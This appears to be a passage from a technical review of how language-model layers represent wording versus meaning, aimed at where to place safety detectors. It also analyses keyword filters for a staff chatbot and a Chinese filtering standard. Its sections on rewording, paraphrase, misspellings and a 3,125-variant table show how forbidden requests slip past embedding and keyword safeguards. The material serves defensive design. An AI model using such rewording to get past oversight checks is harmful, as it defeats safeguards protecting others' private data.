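Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, and Gemma 3 12B, which has 48. For each, they used the pretrained model and a version further trained to follow instructions. They also tested two embedding models: Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has 36 layers, and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, a modified Gemma 3. Developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

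Shared words caused errors throughout the layers. With averaged vectors, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off in later ones, while with last-token vectors it stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. The pretrained and instruction-tuned models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in the later layers, and even there they often failed on SugarCrepe++.

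Averaged vectors generally did better than last-token vectors, most clearly on CounterFact. This is a reason to be cautious about detectors that use only the last token, though most of those are trained classifiers and don't rely on raw distance.

The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions had nearly the same success rates up to about the middle layers, after which the tuned versions' rates rose faster with depth. Rizwan and colleagues infer that the sensitivity to wording comes mainly from pretraining, where word cues are an efficient way to predict the next token. If so, the model's later training does little to help a detector that reads the early layers.

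The instruction placed before each sentence had little effect on the results. Across four versions of the prompt for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, the layer-by-layer curves for averaged vectors had a distance correlation of 0.993, where 1 is the strongest possible relationship. For last-token vectors it was 0.78, and the curves varied mostly in the second half of the network.

### The weak middle

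To investigate what caused these errors, Rizwan and colleagues measured how easily they could read token identity at each layer. For each layer, they trained a separate linear probe on Wikipedia text. Each probe transforms a token's hidden state and predicts the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

Token identity was easiest to read in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. It became somewhat easier to read in later layers, then harder again near the top.

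They measured meaning with tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of tests for text vectors. Some tasks use the distances between vectors directly, for instance to find documents that answer a query. Others train a small classifier on the vectors, for instance to sort bank customers' questions by topic.

Performance on classification, retrieval, sentence similarity and text-pair matching rose from the early layers towards the middle, dropped, and recovered near the top. For the embedding models, it stayed flat or improved slowly through the middle layers, then improved sharply. But performance on reranking, which reorders a list of search results, stayed nearly constant, and performance on clustering generally improved with depth, though unevenly.

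Token identity was hard to read from the vectors at 40–60% of the model's depth, and these vectors also did poorly on tests of meaning. This range covers roughly layers 11 to 17 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and 19 to 29 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B. A model therefore doesn't simply replace information about wording with information about meaning from layer to layer. The weakness also appeared in tasks that use a trained classifier, so it can't be only an artifact of measuring distances.

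Overlap errors were most common in the layers where token identity was hardest to read. This is possible because the probe must pick the exact token from a vocabulary of more than a hundred thousand entries, using only a linear transformation. The distance between two sentences, however, can be small merely because the model has processed nine identical words in nearly the same way, even if no probe can recover those words. "Weak lexical signal" in the middle layers therefore means that exact tokens are hard to decode, but wording can still affect the vectors.

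The results for word meaning differed from those for sentence meaning. Rizwan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 12B to tell which of 1,000 common word senses was in use. Accuracy dropped in the middle layers and only partly recovered in the later ones. An early layer can thus be good at distinguishing word senses, as other studies have also found, but poor at matching a sentence with its paraphrase.

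### Word identity in other models

Li and Subramani provide a partial check on the token-identity result. Overall, they found that word identity fades with depth, but their figures for individual models show two patterns. The table gives the percentage of English words that a linear probe identified correctly:

| Model (layers) | Bottom | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
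| Gemma 2 2B (26) | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28) | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B (32) | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| BERT base (12) | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |

In the three newer models, accuracy dips in the middle layers, partly recovers and then falls again. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar pattern for token identity. In Pythia, GPT-2 and BERT, accuracy falls steadily, so the mid-depth dip may be a feature of some model families rather than of transformers in general. The probes' low selectivity matters less here because the comparison is only between layers.

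Li and Subramani also trained a more flexible probe, a small two-layer network, which identified slightly more words at most depths. They concluded that word identity is easy to read linearly in the early layers and becomes more entangled later. But the flexible probe was less selective, so some of its advantage probably came from memorizing words.

In the middle layers, probes could identify about 60–90% of words from the residual stream but only about 20–40% from the output of the attention heads alone. One would expect this difference if the residual stream carries wording up through the layers while attention mixes in context.

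### How much more a shared word counts than a shared meaning

Probes show whether wording can be read, but not how strongly it affects similarity. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this for single words in nine models. They used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses, and compared pairs of sentences in four conditions:

- the same word in the same sense ("bank" for a lender, twice)
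- the same word in different senses ("bank" for a lender and for a riverside)
- different words with the same meaning ("bank" and "lender")
- unrelated words

For each pair they took the vectors inside the MLP, between its two matrix multiplications, and computed their cosine. They then calculated a ratio from the average similarity in each condition:

R = (same word, different sense − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words)

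R is 0 when a shared word and a shared meaning raise similarity equally, and 1 when only the shared word raises it. If the four averages are 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, in the order of the list, then R = (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.5. Compared with unrelated words, sharing a word adds 0.30 and sharing a meaning adds 0.10, so the word raises similarity three times as much. If the two effects add up, the word raises similarity (1 + R) / (1 − R) times as much as the meaning does.

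R was above zero at every layer of every model Ait Hou and Hwa tested. The table gives some of the values, with the layer number in brackets, counting from zero.

| Model (layers) | First layer | About 25% | About 50% | About 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12) | 0.74 (0) | 0.49 (3) | 0.42 (6) | 0.46 (9) | 0.29 (11) |
| BERT base (12) | 0.66 (0) | 0.47 (3) | 0.37 (6) | 0.23 (9) | 0.21 (11) |
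| Llama 2 13B (40) | 0.91 (0) | 0.26 (10) | 0.48 (20) | 0.34 (30) | 0.26 (39) |

In the first layer of Llama 2 13B, a shared word counts about 20 times as much as a shared meaning. This ratio falls quickly to about 1.7 by layer 10, then rises to nearly three at layer 20, halfway through the model. The rise fits the finding that overlap errors are common at mid-depth, although it does not appear in BERT. The ratios probably overstate the role of wording somewhat, since two synonyms in different sentences rarely mean exactly the same thing.

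A layer with a high R can still contain information about meaning. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the MLP's neurons responded very differently to the two senses of a word. A classifier that used only those neurons identified the sense 91% of the time, compared with 42% for one that used neurons that didn't distinguish the senses. Similarity is computed over all the neurons, so the many that respond to the word affect it much more than the few that respond to its sense. A trained classifier can give those few more weight.

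By the same reasoning, a well-trained classifier might still extract the meaning of requests at a layer that fails the triplet test, even though distance is a bad way to compare them there. Ait Hou and Hwa also found that deleting 20 dimensions that separated words from their synonyms shrank the advantage of a shared word over a shared meaning by 37–51%, and deleting 50 reversed the advantage.

### Models trained to compare meanings

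Embedding models should do best on the triplet test, because their developers train them to place texts with similar meanings close together. The two embedding models that Rizwan and colleagues tested were almost perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did well when the distractor changed the main object but poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation.

Dumpala and colleagues had already found this pattern in earlier embedding models. They applied the same pass condition to each model's final vectors. For comparison, they showed the three captions to four graduate students and asked them to pick the one with a different meaning. The results, in percent correct:

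| How the distractor differs | People | E5-Mistral-7B | Sentence-T5-XL | BGE-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 97.0 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 94.2 |
| Attribute replaced | 98.3 | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Relation replaced | 96.7 | 80.5 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Two attributes swapped | 93.3 | 37.8 | 49.3 | 24.0 |
| Two objects swapped | 96.7 | 33.5 | 47.4 | 15.5 |

E5-Mistral-7B does as well as people when an object changes but no better than guessing when two objects are swapped. BGE-small does far worse than guessing on swaps because it consistently groups the sentences that have the same words. Size alone doesn't solve the problem. E5-Mistral-7B is about 200 times as large as BGE-small and much larger than Sentence-T5-XL, but Sentence-T5-XL beats it on both kinds of swap.

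Rizwan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards using the easiest signal that separates the examples, which is often a different name or object. If few training examples differ only in who does what to whom, the model can do well in training without learning that difference.

The difference can determine whether a request to the staff chatbot is allowed. "Can my manager see my salary?" is a harmless question about policy, while "Can I see my manager's salary?" is a request for a colleague's pay. Their words are almost the same, so a safeguard based on embeddings could easily treat them alike.

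### Effects on tools that use the vectors

Many tools use these vectors to assess meaning. BERTScore, for example, rates a summary by matching each of its tokens to the most similar token in a reference text, and each reference token to the most similar token in the summary. It compares hidden states rather than spelling, so in principle it can give a summary credit for synonyms.

Rizwan and colleagues took 500 news articles with human-written summaries. For each article, they had a language model write a text of similar length that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore, computed from layer 40 of the 48-layer DeBERTa-XLarge, rated this distractor at least as highly as the true summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to a text, made the same error in 20%. The distractors were designed to fool the metrics, so ordinary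 bad summaries would cause fewer errors, but the results show that scores from a late layer can still favour wording over meaning by a wide margin.

Wording also affects which of a model's predictions change when its weights are edited. Rizwan and colleagues used a method called AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to facts stored in Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model. They then tested the model on prompts about other facts, which the edits should not have affected. Its top prediction changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like an edited prompt and 49.3% of those worded differently. Similar wording therefore made unintended changes more common, but most of them can't be attributed to it.

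### Are the middle layers the best or the worst?

The middle layers' weak performance contradicts an influential earlier result. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from every layer on 32 MTEB tasks, using models that included Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT. Some intermediate layer beat the final layer in nearly every task. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the model.

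Both groups agree that the final layer is often not the best, but they disagree about where the best one is. Rizwan and colleagues found that scores usually peaked in the last few layers and that the middle layers were among the weakest.

Skean and colleagues attribute the strength of the middle layers to compression. They measured how widely a prompt's token vectors spread over different directions, which they call prompt entropy, and found a marked dip halfway up in left-to-right models. They argue that the model discards noise there and keeps what matters. Rizwan and colleagues found the same dip, but meaning was hard to read near its lowest point and became clearer only after entropy had begun to rise. KaLM had a similar weak region even though its entropy stayed roughly constant, so compression alone can't explain that weakness.

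A third study, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), reports that the similarity between paraphrases is low in the early layers and high in the central ones. This appears to support the middle layers, but the study compares paraphrases with random pairs of sentences, which share neither meaning nor much wording. A layer's representations can easily separate a paraphrase from a random sentence without separating it from a distractor that reuses the anchor's words.

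The choice of tasks could explain part of the disagreement. Skean and colleagues averaged results over 32 tasks. Ten were clustering or reranking, the two kinds on which Rizwan and colleagues found no mid-depth dip, and none was retrieval, on which they did find one. But the other 22 were classification, pair matching and sentence similarity, and Rizwan and colleagues found a dip on those too, so the mix of tasks can't be the whole explanation.

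Differences between models probably matter more. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) tracked how each text's nearest neighbours changed from one layer to the next in 31 models. In embedding models built on BERT-like networks, neighbours were about as stable in the early layers as in the late ones. In left-to-right models they became more stable towards the last layers, which suggests that these models' grouping of texts settles late. That fits the late peaks Rizwan and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain why Skean and colleagues found the middle layers strongest in Pythia, which is also a left-to-right model. Skean and colleagues did much of their detailed analysis on a version of Pythia with only 410 million parameters. Size and training may therefore account for some of the difference, and running both sets of tasks on both sets of models would show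 how much.

Skean and colleagues also tested how stable each layer's vectors were when they altered the input, but they altered only its spelling, by randomly changing characters and splitting words. A layer that handles those changes well may still fail on a paraphrase, so neither that stability nor a high benchmark average is enough reason to place a detector in the middle layers. A developer would need to test the candidate layers on reworded harmful requests and on harmless requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones.

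## Experiments that find word meaning in the early layers

The early layers are bad at matching whole sentences by meaning in the triplet test, but researchers who study single words get much better results from the same layers. In several models, these researchers can tell which sense of a word is in use within roughly the first quarter of the layers, and some information about meaning is present before the first layer runs.

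### Meaning in the embedding table

*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) tested whether the fixed vectors in the embedding table carry meaning or are arbitrary labels, with the later layers supplying all the meaning. The study used RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT with a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted the vectors into 200 clusters using k-means, which groups nearby vectors, and inspected the clusters by hand. They set aside 74 that consisted mainly of symbols, word fragments or a few specific words. Of the remaining 126, they judged 67 to be clear cases of words grouped by meaning. One contains "funding", "money", "investments", "payments" and "revenue", and others contain words for clothes, body parts or relatives.

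The table therefore contains some information about meaning, but its clusters follow topic more closely than exact meaning. "Frustration" and "excitement" are in the same cluster, as are "smaller" and "bigger". The clusters also depend on form, so "Michael" and "John" appear in one cluster as tokens that follow a space and in another as tokens that don't.

Fixed vectors can carry information about a whole text. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe for the concept of ambition reached 87% accuracy on the average of a text's embeddings in Llama 3 8B, before any of the model's 32 layers had processed them. A probe on the last token's embedding alone was close to chance. The probe on the average can only have relied on which words the texts contained.

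### Telling two senses of a word apart

The Word-in-Context task is the standard test of whether a layer distinguishes the senses of a word. Each item has two sentences containing the same word, and the task is to decide whether the word means the same thing in both. For "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money", the answer is no. People get about 80% of the items right, and guessing gets 50%.

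Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, used the hidden states of the 32-layer Llama 2 to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. At the time, most evidence about layers came from BERT. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the word's hidden states in the two sentences and counted the answer as "same meaning" if it was above a threshold. They set the thresholds on 638 sentence pairs and tested them on another 1,400.

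When a left-to-right model processes "bank" in either phrase, the only preceding word is "the", which isn't enough to determine the sense. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave the model each text twice and took the word's hidden state from the second copy, where it can include information from the whole first copy.

Liu and colleagues also had to correct for anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to share a large common component that gives even unrelated words a high cosine. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. They standardized the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's average over the samples and dividing by its spread.

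The table gives the best accuracy for each method, with the layer in brackets. Layer 0 is the embedding table.

| Model and input | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, text given once | 60.9% (6) | 63.6% (11) |
| Llama 2, text given twice | 64.5% (9) | 68.1% (8) |
| Llama 2, asked for the word's meaning, read at the last token | 71.1% (28) | 72.7% (21) |
| BERT-large (24 layers) | 67.8% (23) | 71.0% (22) |

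When Liu and colleagues read the word's own state, accuracy rose through the lower layers of Llama 2, peaked and then declined, though it stayed above chance through the top layer. In BERT-large, accuracy peaked near the top. They concluded that Llama 2 computes the current word's meaning in its lower layers and then predicts the next word in the layers above. As further evidence, they read the state of the token just before the target word in the second copy, where the model should be predicting that word. Accuracy from this state rose steadily with depth.

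Marques and colleagues summarize this result as a peak around layers 6 to 8, but the corrected figures are layers 8 and 11, and layer 11 is past the first quarter of the model.

The third row of the table matters for safeguards because many detectors read only the last token, where the best layer for telling the senses apart was 21. A word's meaning may therefore be easy to read at the word itself by layer 8 but not become readable at the end of the prompt until much later layers.

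### Later tests on newer models

Liu and colleagues studied one left-to-right model in one language. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, extended the question to 21 models and to Chinese. They used words with two unrelated meanings and had language models write ten sentences for each meaning. Their score is the average similarity between uses in the same sense minus the average similarity between uses in different senses. They measured similarity as an angle in degrees and adjusted both averages using randomly chosen words. A score of zero means the layer doesn't separate the senses.

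| Model (layers) | Best layer in English (score) | Best layer in Chinese (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (28) | 6 (16.9) | 23 (6.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 6 (16.9) | 24 (6.7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28) | 8 (14.0) | 10 (6.9) |
| Qwen2.5 3B (36) | 14 (14.9) | 14 (7.0) |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | 48 (15.8) | 29 (2.5) |

The early peak is well supported for English in the Llama family. It comes somewhat later in Qwen2.5, and GPT-2 XL does best at its last layer. Ma and colleagues concluded that no single depth is best for all models. The same Llama models separate Chinese senses best in their late layers, though much less well than English senses, so the architecture doesn't fix the peak in the early layers.

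Some of the early layers' success at separating word senses may come from grammar. Models separated a word's senses more easily when they were different parts of speech, as with "fly" (an insect or a way of moving), than when they were the same, as with "bank", whose common senses are both nouns. In English, this advantage nearly always peaked at an earlier layer than the one that separated senses best overall.

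A newer study, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026), found a later peak. It measured the cosine distance between two uses of a word in different senses. In Llama 3.2 3B, the median distance was 0.55 in layers 7–16 and 0.48 in both layers 0–6 and layers 17–27.

This is weaker evidence about word senses than the score used by Ma and colleagues, because it doesn't subtract the distance between two uses of the same sense. Any change in the preceding words can move a word's vector. For example, one test sentence begins "The bank of the river", so the model has no information about the sense when it processes "bank", but the word's vector will still differ from the one in "I need to go to the bank". Scott and colleagues found that reordering a sentence's words has a much smaller effect, with a median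 distance of 0.11 in the early layers, but that doesn't rule out the effect of a different opening.

They also swapped hidden states between sentences and compared the model's ten most likely next tokens with those for the sentence the state came from. In Llama 3.2 3B, the overlap was about 30% for swaps in the early layers and 95% in the late ones. Early states could carry the sense and still produce a low overlap, because the remaining layers can also use the surrounding words, which point to the original sense. A late swap almost has to transfer the prediction, because the model computes the prediction from that state.

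### How much the best layer matters

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear probes for 58 properties of words in ten models with 24 to 64 layers. Most of the properties came from human ratings, such as how pleasant a word is or how concrete its meaning is, or from reaction times. The models largely agreed on the order in which the properties peaked across layers. Word frequency and similar properties were easiest to read in early layers, while pleasantness and concreteness peaked later. However, naming a single best layer can exaggerate the differences between layers.

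The peaks were broad, however. When Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged a word's vectors over 50 sentences, the probes kept 80–90% of their best selectivity through large parts of the network. The peaks were sharper and came later when they gave the model the word alone. The apparent location of word meaning therefore depends partly on how researchers obtain the vectors. The last layer was not the best for any property in any model.

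So "early" describes where word meaning first becomes easy to read. It remains readable through most of the model's layers, which means a detector for it wouldn't have to be placed at one exact layer.

### Copying words and copying meanings

These experiments show that word meaning is readable, but not that the model uses it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that it does. Feucht and colleagues studied how four models, including the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, repeat text from earlier in a prompt. Earlier work had found attention heads that copy one token at a time, and they looked for heads that copy whole words.

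To find heads that copy whole words, the experiment used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which can split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The output of one head was patched in just before the word was due to be repeated, to test whether this made "ax" more likely one step later. A head that copies only the next token would make "w" more likely, so a head that makes "ax" more likely is probably carrying information about the whole word.

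The heads that copy words, which the study calls concept heads, hardly overlapped with the heads that copy tokens. The concept heads were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers and attended to the last token of a word, where the model has assembled the word from its tokens. The token-copying heads were more scattered and more common in late layers.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head by replacing its outputs with their averages over ordinary text. Without the strongest concept heads, Llama 2 7B got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy text exactly. Without the strongest token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. When they disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it produced a loose paraphrase. Llama 3 8B, given a short program to copy, rewrote a loop in an equivalent but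 more compact form.

The concept heads seem to carry meaning that is independent of any one language. The researchers took the heads' outputs while the model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

For a concept head to copy a word's meaning, the meaning must already be in the hidden states that the head reads. This suggests that meaning appears early, though not necessarily in the first quarter of the layers, since one of the concept heads in Llama 2 7B is in layer 13. The token heads in late layers also show that models still use exact wording there.

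### From single words to combinations

The evidence so far concerns individual words. The early layers may hold the meaning of each word in a request without yet holding the meaning of the whole request. That would explain how the same layers can do well on word senses but badly on paraphrases.

An informal study posted on a web forum tested this idea most directly. Its author gave Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, very short texts and trained classifiers on the hidden state of the final token:

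| What the classifier had to read | Example | Best layers (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one item | whether an apple is edible | 2–7 |
| A relation between two items | whether an animal eats a food | 8–12 |
| An analogy between four items | seed is to tree as egg is to chicken | 10–15 |

The test with animals and foods was well designed. The author trained the classifier on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, so it couldn't succeed by learning that certain foods always meant "yes". The analogy test also included false versions with only the last two items reversed, which a classifier can't detect from any one pair.

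The study deserves some weight as a demonstration but much less as a source of exact layer numbers, because the author hadn't released the code, one dataset was private, and there were only fifty analogies. The gap between relations and analogies was also small. The author ran the same tests on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, and found two peaks for both relations and analogies, at layers 12–16 and 25–33. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 72B but not in a third large model. The first peak is within the first quarter of the layers, so even relations between words may be readable early in a large model.

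### Merging words and phrases inside the model

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested where a model combines tokens into larger units. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors of several tokens with a single vector, then ran the remaining layers. If the model already treats those tokens as one unit, merging them should do little harm. They merged either the pieces of each word or all the words in each phrase, using a parser to find the phrases.

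In the main task, the model had to name a word from its definition. The researchers used only questions that the model normally answered correctly. The table shows the percentage it got wrong after they kept only the last token's vector from each unit:

| Model (layers) | Merged into | Bottom | 25% of depth | 75% | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (36) | words | 23.1 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
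| GPT-2 Large (36) | phrases | 91.1 | 86.3 | 32.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (36) | words | 14.9 | 17.9 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (36) | phrases | 89.2 | 88.2 | 39.9 | 2.4 |

A quarter of the way through the layers, merging the pieces of words did modest damage, while merging words into phrases made most answers wrong. Aljaafari and colleagues concluded that models keep tokens separate well into the intermediate layers and combine them across much of the stack. They attribute this to training, which rewards a model for preserving whatever helps it predict the next token. Neighbouring tokens carry mostly different information, so merging them early would lose some of it.

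The contrast between words and phrases fits the idea that combined meaning comes later, but it could have other causes. In this task, merging word pieces shortened the input by only about 3% in these two models, because most words were already single tokens. Merging phrases affects far more of the text. Removing any tokens would also be expected to do less damage with depth, because by the upper layers the final position already contains most of the relevant information from them.

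The results for words are less consistent than they appear in the table. In two other tasks, where the models completed short prompts with a synonym or a more general term, averaging the vectors within each word at 25% of depth ruined 77–99% of the answers across the eight models. The merging method also made a large difference. In the definition task at the same depth, Llama 3 8B lost 5.9% of its answers with averaging but 94.6% when the researchers kept only the last token. Some of the damage may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from combining meanings too soon.

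A control with randomly grouped tokens gives better evidence for word units in the early layers. In a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on the definition task, merging tokens at 25% of the model's depth gave 92.3% accuracy when the tokens were pieces of words and 37.0% when they were grouped at random, averaged over four ways of merging.

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that meaning can be available across several tokens before any single token holds it. Probes on Llama-based models identified drug classes almost perfectly from the sum of the vectors for a drug group's name, but did much worse with any single token. A detector that pools tokens may therefore pick up more information than one that uses only the last token. But the sum also reveals which tokens the name contains, so the probes may have used wording as well as meaning.

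### Predictions for synonyms and paraphrases

These experiments support a limited version of the account. Rough word meaning is present from the embedding table onward, and in recent English-language tests, a word's correct sense can often be read about a quarter of the way through the model. Meanings that depend on several words tend to appear in later layers. The division isn't strict, since choosing the right sense of "bank" requires combining it with other words.

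An early-layer detector for the staff chatbot should therefore have some chance of catching a synonym. If it learned to block "What is Dana's salary?", it might also block "What is Dana's pay?", because "salary" and "pay" have related vectors. It would have to respond to what the two words have in common without reacting to every word about money. The chance should be better near the end of the first quarter of the layers than in the first layer, where Ait Hou and Hwa found that a shared word outweighs a shared meaning by the most.

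That comparison supports part of the prediction, but none of the experiments on word meaning trained a detector on one word and tested it on requests containing a synonym.

A full paraphrase such as "How much does Dana earn in a year?" should be harder to detect, because a detector has to combine several words. The account predicts that early layers will often fail and later ones will do better. The triplet test by Rizwan and colleagues showed this pattern for distances between sentences, but it didn't use a trained detector of requests.

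The forum study found relations and analogies easiest to read at layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.2 3B, which overlap with the middle layers where Rizwan and colleagues found sentence meaning hard to read. Detecting one relation in a short text with a classifier is easier than comparing the full content of two sentences with a distance measure. This may explain part of the conflict, but Rizwan and colleagues also found the middle-layer dip on some tasks that used trained classifiers.

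If the account is right, detectors trained at each layer on plainly worded requests should start to catch synonym substitutions several layers earlier than paraphrases.

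## A keyword filter tested on reworded requests

A keyword filter checks a request before any layer of a model processes it. It doesn't use any meaning that the embedding table or the early layers may hold, so its results show how well a safeguard can do with wording alone. The staff chatbot's filter blocks "What is Dana's salary?" but misses all four kinds of rewording. A longer keyword list would miss fewer requests but also block more harmless messages.

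### How the filter works

The simplest filter searches the text for each string on its list. It would find "pay" inside "repay" and "papaya", so most filters require a match to start and end at the edge of a word. An entry can also be a phrase, such as "Dana's salary", which matches fewer messages.

One entry can cover many strings if it is a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of characters. For example, "sal+ar(y|ies)" matches "salary" and "salaries" with one or more l's, so it also catches "sallary".

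Many filters normalise text before searching it by converting capitals to lower case, removing accents, replacing look-alike characters and collapsing repeated spaces. This helps them catch simply disguised words, but too much normalisation creates false matches. If a filter deletes every space, "stop a year early" becomes "stopayearearly", which contains "pay".

Listing every misspelling by hand is impractical. Dropping, changing or adding one letter, or swapping two neighbouring ones, can turn "salary" into 337 other strings. A filter can match anything within one such change of a listed word, but this works badly for short words, because a filter for "pay" would also match "day", "may", "say", "way" and "play".

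Developers still use keyword filters because they are fast and need little computing power. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) measured about 8 milliseconds per query for a check based on shared words and about 2.9 seconds for one that calls a language model. Keyword filters are also predictable, since the same text always gets the same result. They are easy to audit because the matching entry fully explains why a message was blocked, and an administrator can delete a bad entry without retraining anything.

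### 3,125 ways to ask

Suppose a request for Dana's salary has five slots, each with five interchangeable wordings:

| Opening | Verb | Person | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | tell me | Dana's | salary | at present |
| Could you | show me | Dana Reed's | pay | right now |
| Can you | give me | Ms Reed's | wages | as of today |
| Would you | send me | D. Reed's | earnings | for this year |
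| Kindly | look up | my colleague Dana's | compensation | for the current year |

Any choice from one column goes with any choice from the others, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 versions. A filter entry for one complete sentence blocks one version, while an entry for the word "salary" blocks all 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 versions that use it, or 20%.

The gap widens as requests get longer. With a sixth slot there are 15,625 versions. Blocking a full sentence still stops only one of them, while blocking the word "salary" stops 3,125, still 20%. Lists of single words therefore work better against rewording than lists of sentences.

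The count treats all versions as equally likely, but people use some wordings far more than others. If staff aren't trying to avoid the filter, a list of the most common wordings would stop a larger share of their requests than the share of versions it contains. Someone who is trying to avoid it can choose a wording that isn't on the list.

The table also understates the problem, because it includes only synonyms and small changes of phrasing. "How much does Dana earn in a year?" fits none of the slots, and neither does the request to fill in Dana's line in a draft budget.

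### Missed requests and false alarms

Adding a word to the list can only increase the number of messages the filter blocks, both forbidden and harmless. If m of the five money words are on the list, the filter blocks m × 625 of the 3,125 versions, so its recall is m/5. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that contain at least one of the m words.

Words differ in how many false alarms they cause for each request they stop. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 messages staff send each month ask for a colleague's salary, with ten requests using each of five money words. If 100 harmless messages contain "salary", banning it stops ten forbidden requests and causes ten false alarms per request stopped. If another 400 harmless messages contain "pay", banning it stops ten more requests but causes 40 false alarms per request. A sensible list starts with the words that cause the fewest false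 alarms per request stopped, so each further gain in recall tends to bring more false alarms than the last.

Requiring two matches can reduce false alarms, but only at the risk of missing more forbidden requests. If the filter blocks "salary" only in messages that also name a colleague, it lets through both the harmless question "When does my salary arrive this month?" and the forbidden question "What salary does the new head of sales get?"

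Reframing is the hardest case for any keyword list. The words in the budget request, such as "draft", "budget" and "line", are common in harmless office messages, so banning them would block a lot of normal work while stopping very few forbidden requests. Trained classifiers also raise false alarms of this kind, which XSTest measures using harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

### A standard that calls for keyword lists

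At least one official standard explicitly calls for keyword lists. *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

The standard requires providers to use keywords, classification models and other means to check what users enter. They must also warn users that repeatedly entering illegal or "unhealthy" information will lead to measures such as suspension. For models that run on a user's device, providers must check the output with technologies such as keyword libraries, and update the libraries regularly when the device is online.

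The "GB/T" prefix in the standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, means it is recommended rather than mandatory. But its introduction says it supports the filing and registration of AI services, which gives providers a practical reason to follow it. CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

An appendix to the standard describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly. The library should cover 17 risks, with at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and criminal risks and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so providers have wide discretion over the rest. The standard labels the appendix as reference material, so the figures are guidance.

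Storing three requests as full sentences, with 3,125 versions of each, would take up 9,375 of the library's ten thousand entries. The library therefore has to consist mostly of words and short phrases, which also match harmless messages.

The appendix also limits overcaution. A model should refuse at least 95% of test questions that it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer must include some about China's political system, history and beliefs, and about gender and health, where harmless and forbidden questions are likely to share vocabulary. But the 5% limit applies to the model's own refusals, so harmless questions blocked by a keyword filter in front of the model might not count towards it.

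Keyword checks on a model's output can miss reworded text even when no one is trying to evade them. In *Nevermind*, Kim (2024) prevented a model from producing certain words by setting their probability to zero, and the model wrote similar words or misspellings instead. Kim shows this in a sample conversation but doesn't measure how often it happens. A filter that only checks finished text doesn't push the model towards substitutes, but it would still miss any that the model happened to use.

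### Eight patterns and 300 paraphrases

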